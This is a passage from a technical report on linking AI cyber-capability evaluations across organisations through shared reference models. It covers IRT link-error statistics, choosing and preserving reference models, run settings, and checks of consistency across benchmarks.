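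| 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If a reference model is unusually good at exploiting browsers, adding more browser tasks measures that unusual strength more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Ten models on 100 tasks each give a slightly smaller link error than five models on 1,000 tasks each, with a fifth as many task attempts.

Extra reference models can't remove all of the error. If a new model has taken only one of the task sets, its own quirk adds another s² to the variance of its position on the other set. With s = 0.3 and unlimited tasks, the total error is 0.35 logits with three reference models, 0.33 with five and 0.31 with twenty. In the first section's example, model X led model Y by 0.48 logits, with a standard error of 0.36 from sampling noise alone. Including quirks of this size raises the standard error to 0.50, so the lead is no longer even suggestive.

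Link error matters most to people who compare many models at once. The quirks of twenty new models largely average out, but an error in the link shifts all twenty in the same direction. An institute estimating the average gap between open-weight and closed models therefore benefits more from a longer ladder than a developer placing a single model does.

### Link error when the units differ

If the task sets may have different units, the evaluator has to fit a straight line to the reference models' positions on the two sets. The link error then depends on where a new model falls:

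link error at x = s × √(1/k + (x − mean)²/Sxx)

Here x is the new model's position on the first set, "mean" is the average position of the reference models, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1/k term comes from uncertainty in the line's height at its centre, as before. The other term comes from uncertainty in the slope, whose standard error is s/√Sxx. The effect of an error in the slope is zero at the centre and grows in proportion to the distance from it.

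For reference models at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 logits, the mean is 2 and Sxx is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. With s = 0.3, the error at x = 4 is 0.3 × √(1/5 + 4/10) = 0.23. The table compares this ladder with some alternatives.

| Positions of the reference models | Error at x = 2 | Error at x = 4 | Error at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0, 2 and 4 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
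| Ten, evenly spaced from 0 to 4 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

How widely the reference models are spread matters as much as how many there are. At x = 4, two models at the ends of the range give a smaller error than five models bunched in the middle. A designer could reduce the error further by putting all the models at the two ends, but could not then tell whether the relationship curves in between.

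The formula also treats the positions on the first task set as exact, although they contain noise too. Because of this noise, an ordinary regression would give a slightly different link depending on which task set was on the horizontal axis. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a chapter in a standard reference work on educational testing, lists symmetry among the requirements for making two tests' scores interchangeable, meaning that converting a score from one test to the other and back must return the original score. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide from the makers of a program for fitting Rasch models, avoids the asymmetry by using the ratio of the two standard deviations as the slope. The choice of slope makes little difference when the reference models are several logits apart and s is 0.3, but it can matter when they are bunched together.

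### How large s is likely to be

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the available evidence suggests that s may often be larger. For the ECI, Epoch AI starts by assuming that a benchmark score near 50% typically misses its predicted value by about 10 percentage points, or 0.4 logits. This implies an s of nearly 0.6 for the difference between two such benchmarks, although that figure also includes sampling noise and differences in how the tests were run. The shifts of 0.36 and 1.25 logits for the two CAISI benchmarks above have a similar standard deviation, 0.63, but an estimate from two models is very rough.

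Both figures are for single benchmarks, and a task set that mixes several kinds of cyber task should have a smaller s because some of the quirks average out. If s is still 0.6, link errors with unlimited tasks are double those at 0.3, and a designer needs 20 models to get the same error as five models at 0.3. With 100 tasks per set, the error for five models increases less, from 0.18 to 0.30 logits, because the sampling noise stays the same.

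Evaluators can estimate s from how far the reference models fall from the fitted line, but a short ladder gives a poor estimate. Fitting the line uses two of the k observations, leaving k − 2 to estimate the scatter. The usual correction is to widen the 95% margin of error by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t-distribution. The next table assumes an estimate of 0.3.

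| Reference models | Multiplier | 95% margin at the centre of the ladder, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | ±2.20 |
| 4 | 4.3 | ±0.65 |
| 5 | 3.2 | ±0.43 |
| 6 | 2.8 | ±0.34 |
| 8 | 2.4 | ±0.26 |
| 10 | 2.3 | ±0.22 |

Three models are enough to detect a bad link but not to confirm a good one, because a margin of 2.2 logits is more than half the length of a typical ladder. Adding models narrows the margin, but most of the narrowing comes by the fifth or sixth model, and going from eight to ten narrows it by only 0.04 logits.

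These calculations all assume that the quirks are independent, which may not be true of models from the same developer. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They regard this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills. If the quirks of six reference models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the six reduce link error only as much as 1.7 independent models would. Adding a fourth model from the same company may therefore reduce link error very little.

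### Estimating task difficulty takes many more models

The statistical analysis can include more models than the few on the ladder. Evaluators who fit an IRT model task by task also need to estimate how hard each task is, and they can estimate this using results from every model they have tested. CAISI fits its overall capability scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the average benchmark had scores from about 35 models.

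A ladder of five models would be far too small to estimate a task's difficulty precisely. Under the one-parameter model, if N models of known ability each attempt a task once, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√N logits. That minimum is 0.89 logits for five models and 0.34 for 35. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the error changes with sample size in simulations with 25 to 1,000 test-takers.

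Estimating a separate slope for each task takes still more models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt with 15. The one-parameter fit converged and preserved the models' ranking. The two-parameter fit, which adds a slope for each item, never converged, even with constraints on the slopes. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, and it made the ranking slightly worse. The paper cites a conventional minimum of 200 test-takers for stable two-parameter estimates. Few institutes have 200 models to run on a private cyber task set, so most will have to use the one-parameter model, even though its assumption of equal slopes did not hold on the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested.

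*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of whether IRT works with so few test-takers. The researchers note that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which statisticians developed the standard tools. AI models' capabilities may also form clusters or a lopsided distribution. The researchers took realistic question properties and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then generated artificial results under three common IRT models. This let them compare each estimation tool's results with the true values.

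A simulation study compared four tools for estimating model rankings and question properties across 18,000 conditions. Two are established statistical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. The other two, variational inference and a neural network method, are designed for larger datasets, but their estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed.

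A ladder has both problems by design, since it is small and its models are spread evenly instead of clustering around an average. Evaluators should therefore estimate task difficulties from the widest panel of models available, and use the ladder to connect one organisation's panel with another's. The panels can differ as long as they all include the reference models. An evaluator with no such panel is better off using overall scores and the simple shift than fitting hundreds of task difficulties to five models.

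### Minimum numbers in educational testing

Exam designers have faced a similar choice for decades, though they mostly link tests through shared questions, called anchor items, rather than shared test-takers. Moses reports a long-standing recommendation, from 1971, to use at least 20 anchor items or 20% of the items on the test. The anchor items should also represent the whole test and have a similar average difficulty. *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results* (Ricker and von Davier, 2007) found that bias in the converted scores tended to increase as the anchor test got shorter.

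The rule of 20 doesn't transfer directly to AI models, because adding a question to an exam takes each candidate a few minutes, while adding a reference model means running it on every task set. But the statistics are much the same. When thousands of people answer each anchor item, sampling noise is small and the main error comes from items that are unusually hard for one group. This error averages out as items are added. A ladder of five is short by the rule of 20. Twenty reference models would halve its link error, from 0.13 to 0.07 logits at s = 0.3.

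Winsteps gives lower minimums, recommending at least five common items in practice. It calls a single item "obviously too fragile." Three spread across the range would perhaps be enough, but one or two of them might malfunction. For linking through shared test-takers, which is what a ladder does, it also recommends at least five people spread across the ability range. It advises plotting their results on the two tests with a line through them, considering whether to drop anyone far from the line, and then redrawing it.

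According to Moses, the simplest design is to give the same people both tests, and it can work with relatively small samples. Its usual difficulties, such as fatigue and learning, don't arise with AI models. Moses gives no universal sample size. The number depends on the standard error that the testing programme can accept, and for a ladder, the formulas above give the standard error.

### What each extra model costs

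The computing cost depends on the task set. CAISI allows each model up to 1 million weighted tokens per task on CTF-Archive-Diamond, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a fraction. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter, reports that the benchmark has 285 challenges, so one attempt at each would use at most 285 million weighted tokens. At an illustrative price of $20 per million, that is $5,700 per model, or about $46,000 for a ladder of eight. Actual costs should be lower because models often finish early. The newsletter reports that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering challenge in about ten minutes for $1.73. Repeated attempts would raise the total, and every participating evaluator has to pay for its own runs.

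These sums are modest for a government institute or a large developer, and the practical work may be the greater burden. For each closed model on the ladder, evaluators need an agreement with its developer, often including access to a version without the safeguards that make it refuse cyber tasks. Open models can also be hard to test fully. When CAISI and UK AISI evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. A reference model adds much less to the link if some evaluators can run it on only part of their task sets.

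### A recommended range

Five to eight reference models per domain is sensible for most ladders, with every participating evaluator running all of them. Five is the minimum because it leaves a usable check if one model drops out, and because evaluators with fewer can hardly estimate their own link error. Designers should prefer seven or eight if they need extra rungs around a threshold, if several models come from the same developer, or if early results suggest that s is well above 0.3. Beyond eight, each extra reference model costs as much as the last but narrows the margin only slightly, and most of the error in a new model's position comes from that model's own quirk.

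An evaluator who needs a quick answer can start with three models, at the bottom, middle and top of the range, but should call the comparison provisional. An institute that tracks small differences between large groups of models has reason to use more than eight, because link error does not average out across the group. If s is 0.6 or more, the designer should first find out which skills the task sets do not share, because separate ladders for those skills may cost less than running 20 models to average out the differences.

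## Selecting the models and fixing how they are run

Several models may be capable enough to fill a rung, but some make much better reference models than others. A designer can use seven criteria to choose among them.

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| An exact, unchanging version | If two evaluators run different versions, the gap between the versions looks like a difference between their tasks |
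| Continued availability to every evaluator | An evaluator who can't run a model can't use it to link a new task set |
| No refusals that hide capability | A refusal counts as a failure, so the model looks weaker than it is |
| A typical skill profile | A model with lopsided skills has a large quirk, which adds to link error |
| More than one developer | Models from one company may share quirks, and one company's decision can remove several rungs at once |
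| Affordable running cost | Every evaluator has to run every reference model, often several times per task |
| Little exposure to the test material | A model that has seen the answers to one task set does better on that set than its ability warrants |

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that could solve half of a task set but refuses a fifth of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, scores 40%, which is 0.41 logits too low. Refusals also depend on how a task is worded. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without that framing. Designers should therefore count refusals on the task sets that the ladder will link. A few refusals are manageable. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and AISI got past this by retrying them.

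Exposure is harder to detect. Older models usually can't have trained on newly written private tasks, because those tasks didn't exist when the models' training ended. A designer can also check whether a model does relatively better on public tasks than on private ones, but the result may be unclear. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by about 0.8 logits both on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and on PortBench, CAISI's non-public test of translating programs between languages. It trails GPT-5.5 by 0.3 logits on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.6 on PortBench. The comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that GLM-5.2 had an unfair advantage on the public test, but the comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't, and GPT-5.5 may simply be very good at translating programs.

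### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is the safest choice for a rung that has to last. Once evaluators have downloaded the weights, the developer can't change or withdraw the model. Evaluators can also run it on private servers, so secret tasks never reach the developer. It often costs less to run, too. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on one of its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

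The main drawback of open-weight models is that they trail the frontier, by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in general capability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ladder made only of open-weight models would therefore usually stop a few months short of the newest closed models.

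Closed models can fill that gap, but often not for long. Four of the five models in the example cyber ladder above are Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists one of them as already retired and another as due to be retired within weeks.

| Reference model | Status on the developer's own service, early December 2026 | Open-weight model at a similar level on AISI's narrow tasks |
|---|---|---|
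| Sonnet 4.5 | Retired on 30 November 2026 | None reported |
| Opus 4.5 | Due to retire on 22 January 2027 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Opus 4.6 | Due to stay until at least 5 February 2027 | GLM-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | No shutdown announced | None reported |
| Mythos Preview | Deprecated, with no retirement date yet | None reported |

Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3, which it has used as a stand-in for a model just below the High threshold. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025, fix the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can keep its existing scores after the shutdown, but evaluators will no longer be able to run either model on new benchmarks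 through its developer's standard service.

Sometimes the model changes while its name stays the same. Since October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Google's notes, as copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, the same will happen to Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after its release. An evaluator who missed the notice would record another model's results under the old name. Requests for a retired Anthropic model fail instead, which is much safer for a ladder. Google has also limited its Gemini 2.5 models to previous users, so an evaluator who joined a ladder late might not have been able to run them.

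Model versions for cyber work may refuse less, but they can be harder to obtain and keep. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.5-cyber-preview on 1 February 2027 after less than three months' notice, and its policy allows as little as two weeks' notice for preview models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive work, but only approved users can access it.

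### Mixing open and closed models

Most ladders should use open-weight models for the lower and middle rungs, which evaluators may need for years, and closed models for the top. In the example ladder, DeepSeek V4 Pro could replace Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 could replace Opus 4.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a candidate for a higher rung, but evaluators would first have to measure its cyber skills, since Raschka's comparison covers only general capability.

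These substitutes are inexact. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 gets only about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also does relatively worse there than on narrow tasks. If open-weight models generally have this weakness, a ladder with open models at the bottom and closed ones at the top will look more spread out on cyber ranges than on narrow tasks. The designer could mistake the wider spread for a difference between the units of the two task sets. Including an open and a closed model of about the same level in the middle of the ladder would reveal the problem, because the closed model would get further on the ranges.

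### Keeping retired models available

A retired model can still be a reference model if its developer keeps the weights and lets evaluators use them. Anthropic has made the clearest promise to keep weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, it said it would keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed this as going beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

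OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no such promise. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for historians, according to LatestLY, but this was an informal remark about one model.

Evaluators need reference models to be accessible as well as preserved. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception by letting outsiders request continued access through its API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for every model. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform set their own retirement dates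 for the Claude models they operate, so a model may remain available there for longer.

The organisers of a ladder could ask for less than permanent access. For example, a developer could bring back its retired reference models for a few weeks each year so that approved evaluators could run new task sets. This should cost much less than serving the models all year. The agreement should name the exact checkpoint (the particular saved copy of the model), because Anthropic's promise may not cover intermediate checkpoints that it neither released nor used widely.

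Without such an agreement, evaluators should run a model on every task set they have while the model is still available. METR managed this for o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 when it was revising its tasks. It produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Published results for "Mythos Preview" come from two quite different versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the version that Anthropic gave to selected companies on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software.

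Epoch AI made one index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build attacks on software flaws. The early checkpoint scored very close to GPT-5.5. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The size of the April version's lead is uncertain, but Epoch AI concludes that it was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks.

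This confusion helps explain why some people said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was true of the early version. Scores on several benchmarks in early comparisons were also close to the maximum, which would have hidden much of the April version's lead. It was the April version that completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range.

Mixing up the two would make a ladder's comparisons less accurate. Suppose the April version is one logit more capable, and evaluator A runs the early checkpoint while evaluator B runs the April version. With five reference models, B's task set would look 0.2 logits easier than it is. This error would be about as large as the link error of 0.18 calculated earlier for five models with 100 tasks per set, and adding tasks would not reduce it.

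A model's usual label may not identify which checkpoint was run. Anthropic's API name for Mythos Preview, claude-mythos-preview, has no date, unlike claude-opus-4-5-20251101, and CAISI's results table lists only "Mythos Preview". For a closed model, evaluators should ask the developer to confirm in writing which checkpoint they are running. For an open-weight model, they can check that they have the same weights by comparing checksums, short codes computed from the files.

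### METR's comparison of two evaluation programs

Results also depend on the software that runs the test. This software gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out its commands and returns the output. METR built its own, Vivaria, in 2023 and later moved to Inspect, an open-source program from AISI. To see whether the move affected results, METR compared how five models did on the same tasks in both programs.

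METR reports each model's results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Vivaria, minutes (interval) | Inspect, minutes (interval) | Change | Significant difference in task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% | No |
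| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% | No |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% | No |

The significance tests compared each model's scores task by task, not its time horizons. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores between the two setups, and both did better in Vivaria. If the software made no difference, two or more significant results out of five would occur about 2% of the time, assuming independent tests at the usual 5% level. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools they were run with.

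Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by about the same proportion as GPT-4o's fell, but the difference in its scores was not significant. This is probably because its time horizon depends heavily on a small number of long tasks, so a few extra successes can raise it a lot. The wide interval fits this explanation.

A software change that helped every model equally would not harm a ladder, because the scores of the reference models and the new model would all shift together. METR's results suggest that the software helps some models and not others, which adds to the models' quirks. The five models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times o3's in Inspect, although part of that change is probably noise.

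The effect can be small. When METR ran three of the models on its revised task set, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, and the other two models' horizons changed by about a minute. It is still safest for all evaluators to use the same software. An evaluator whose tasks need special software can run two or three reference models in both that software and the shared software, as METR did with Vivaria and Inspect, and include any difference in the link error.

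### Attempts, budgets and prompts

Evaluators using the same software can still define the conditions differently. The number of attempts matters most. AISI reports the average success rate over its attempts at each task, while OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 20% by AISI's method and 93% by OpenAI's, a difference of 4 logits.

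A token budget needs to specify how tokens are counted as well as how many are allowed. CAISI counts each new input token as 23% of an output token, then adds 2% of an output token for every input token processed, including text the model rereads at each step. A model that writes 300,000 tokens, receives 1 million new ones and processes 20 million input tokens in total therefore uses 930,000 weighted tokens. This is within CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens for a hacking puzzle, although the raw count is over 20 million. AISI, by comparison, allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks.

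Even the wording of a prompt can matter. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on its mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on one of these benchmarks, a set of problems from a Princeton competition, and a five-point drop from that score is about 0.8 logits.

Evaluators can no longer control some settings, such as temperature, which determines how random a model's output is. Test records used to include temperature as standard, but Anthropic removed it from its API in October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. Evaluators of closed models should instead record the API version and date, and run each task several times to average out the randomness.

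### A specimen record

CAISI's published setup for GLM-5.2 is a good template for the record that should accompany each reference model. The table below applies it to CTF-Archive-Diamond, the collection of hacking puzzles described earlier. The last column lists what another evaluator would need to repeat the run exactly.

| Item | CAISI's entry for GLM-5.2 | Further detail for a shared ladder |
|---|---|---|
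| Version | Open weights that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, from the Hugging Face website | Checksum of the files |
| Hosting | CAISI's own cloud servers, with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips | Name and version of the serving software |
| Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) | FP8, or 8 bits per number, which Z.ai itself seems to use for customers | None |
| Settings | Z.ai's recommended context length, output limit, temperature, top_p and system prompt, with maximum thinking | The actual values and the full prompt |
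| Tools | Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools | Inspect version and list of tools |
| Token budget | 1 million weighted tokens per task | Number of tasks on which the model ran out |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals left in place, with no extra filters | Number of refused tasks |
| Attempts per task | Not stated, though the standard error fits one attempt at each of 285 puzzles | Number of attempts and scoring rule |
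| Check on the setup | Reproduced Z.ai's own scores on GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Both sets of scores, side by side |
| Result | 39.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 points | Result of every attempt at every task |

The safeguards entry would be different for a closed model. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, when it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The public versions have these filters on, so an evaluator without special access would in effect test a different reference model. CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so its scores may still slightly understate what some of them can do.

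Reproducing the developer's scores takes little effort and can catch a faulty installation or damage from quantization, but it misses smaller errors. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score of 91.4% has a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of nearly 4 points, or about 0.4 logits, could be mistaken for noise. Science and mathematics questions also don't test the agent's tools or the token budget. Before starting on any private tasks, a second evaluator could test both by repeating CAISI's run on the hacking puzzles, which are public, and checking that GLM-5.2 again solves about 39% of them.

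## Checking that the ladder holds across task sets

A ladder can link two task sets only if the reference models keep roughly the same order and spacing on both. Designers should check this before anyone places a new model on the ladder, because no one can tell from a placement alone whether the link is sound. The check requires results for every reference model on at least two task sets.

### The order-and-spacing test

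1. Choose two task sets on which most of the reference models score between about 10% and 90%.
2. Convert each score p to a logit, and divide its standard error by p(1−p) to put that in logits too.
3. Compare the order. A reversal is convincing only if each model's lead, on the set where it is ahead, is more than about twice its standard error.
4. Compare the spacing. For each pair of models, subtract the lead on one set from the lead on the other, and compare the result with its standard error.

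The range in step 1 matters because all-or-nothing results show which model is better but not by how much. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The Astra models are clearly better at this cyber range, but the gap between 0% and 100% is infinite in logits.

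The test can miss large misfits when the task sets are small. With 100 tasks per set and scores near 50%, the difference between two leads has a standard error of 0.40 logits, so evaluators will reliably detect only misfits well above 0.8 logits. With 1,000 tasks per set, the standard error falls to 0.13 logits.

A high correlation between two sets of scores can't replace the test, because the correlation depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose the quirks have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits. Five reference models spread evenly over four logits would then show a correlation of about 0.92, while five spread over one logit would show about 0.41. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its benchmark data, where the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlation.

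### Three models on two cyber benchmarks

CAISI's July 2026 results allow a small version of the test, with three closed models on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench | In logits | CTF-Archive-Diamond | In logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | −0.38 ± 0.05 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 0.87 ± 0.13 |
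| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | −0.49 ± 0.05 | 48.4% ± 3.0 | −0.06 ± 0.12 |

Subtracting the logits gives the leads.

| Lead, in logits | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.8 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.94 ± 0.18 | 0.83 ± 0.19 |
| Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 | 0.67 ± 0.06 | −0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.89 ± 0.19 |

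Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by about the same distance on both benchmarks. GPT-5.5 is barely ahead of Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench but far ahead on the hacking puzzles, and the difference is more than four times its standard error. Comparing only the order of the models would have missed this problem, because GPT-5.5 overtakes Mythos Preview on the puzzles by only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

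A difference in units can't explain the misfit either. A straight line through the two Anthropic models' results predicts that GPT-5.5 would solve about 51% of the puzzles, but it solved 70.5%.

Eight models make 28 pairs, so on a longer ladder it is easier to compare all the models with a single statistic. For each model, the evaluator takes the shift (its logit on one set minus its logit on the other), subtracts the weighted average shift, divides by the shift's standard error and squares the result. If the shifts differ only by noise, the sum of these squares for three models will exceed 6.0 about one time in twenty, and here it is 27.

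### Partial credit on ExploitBench

The ExploitBench logits are only descriptive, because the benchmark gives partial credit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack into 16 "flags", from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and CAISI reports the share of flags a model captures. The logit of that share is not the log-odds of solving a task, so the one-parameter model does not strictly apply.

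Partial credit could distort the comparison because nearly every model reaches the faulty code, which sets a floor under the scores. If all three models captured both flags for reaching it on every bug, removing those flags would change the leads over Opus 4.8 to 0.93 logits for Mythos Preview and 0.14 for GPT-5.5, but the misfit would remain.

The standard errors may also be too small. They are about as large as 2,000 independent flags would produce, which is roughly the total for 41 bugs with 16 flags each over three runs. But flags on the same bug are not independent, because each stage of an attack builds on earlier ones. Even if the true standard errors on ExploitBench were five times as large, the difference of 0.83 would still be 2.2 standard errors.

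### Finding the cause of a misfit

**Repeating the run** is the easiest way to catch a faulty installation or an unlucky result. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24%, according to TechInformed. The difference of 0.15 logits is too small to explain GPT-5.5's misfit but large enough to matter when two models are close together.

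Evaluators should confirm that they ran the same checkpoint on both task sets, then look for settings that help some models more than others. Lee and Brumley's experiments with coaching show how large such effects can be. In one version of their test, the software prompted models to submit partial work, or to continue if they stopped early. They counted the bugs on which each model gained some controlled access to memory inside the browser engine's sandbox, an intermediate stage of an attack.

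| Model | Bugs without coaching (of 41) | Bugs with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |

Coaching increased GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 from 0.12 to 1.03 logits, a change as large as the misfit in CAISI's data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, at least partly because failed calls to its API ended many runs early. But coaching is unlikely to explain the misfit, because CAISI ran ExploitBench with coaching on. Without it, GPT-5.5 would probably have done worse on ExploitBench, and the misfit would have been larger.

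The budgets are a more plausible cause. CAISI limited models to 300 messages per task on ExploitBench but to 1 million weighted tokens on the puzzles. A token limit favours models that write less per step, and Lee and Brumley found that output per step varied about threefold between models. If GPT-5.5 writes less per step than the Claude models, the token limit would have given it more steps on the puzzles. Repeating the puzzles with a message limit would test this.

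**Refitting with each model left out in turn** can show whether one model is the problem, because the other two should agree once it is gone. With all three models, the average shift from ExploitBench to the puzzles is 0.67 logits.

| Model left out | Average shift of the other two | Gap between the other two | Left-out model's distance from their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
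| Mythos Preview | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The other two models agree with each other but not with GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 looks like the outlier. However, both of the others come from Anthropic and may agree because they share a quirk. With two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, the Anthropic model might have looked like the outlier instead.

CAISI's software benchmarks give some support to this explanation.

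| Lead over Opus 4.8, in logits | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| PortBench | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.24 | −0.46 |

The gap between the two Anthropic models varies by 0.7 logits across the four benchmarks, while GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 varies by 1.4. GLM-5.2, from a third developer, shifts by 0.87 from ExploitBench to the puzzles, about halfway between GPT-5.5's shift and those of the Anthropic models. Even without GPT-5.5, the other three models' shifts differ by more than noise would explain.

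### Dropping a model, down-weighting it or splitting the ladder

Designers should drop a reference model only if they find a fault specific to it, such as frequent refusals on one task set or prior exposure to the answers. An unusual shift is not enough, because the new models evaluators place on the ladder will have quirks too.

Down-weighting suits a model that looks unusual for no known reason. Giving GPT-5.5 half the weight of the other two would produce a shift of 0.56 logits, compared with 0.67 at full weight and 0.39 without it. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) automates a similar idea for combining benchmark scores. Its method predicts each score from the model's estimated ability, gives less weight to scores far from the prediction and then estimates the abilities again. It also gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, so that near-duplicates don't dominate.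 Applied to all the eligible benchmarks, the method predicted models' rankings on held-out benchmarks better than a curated set of ten did (average rank correlation of 0.84 versus 0.80). Equal weights did just as well, so most of this gain came from keeping more data.

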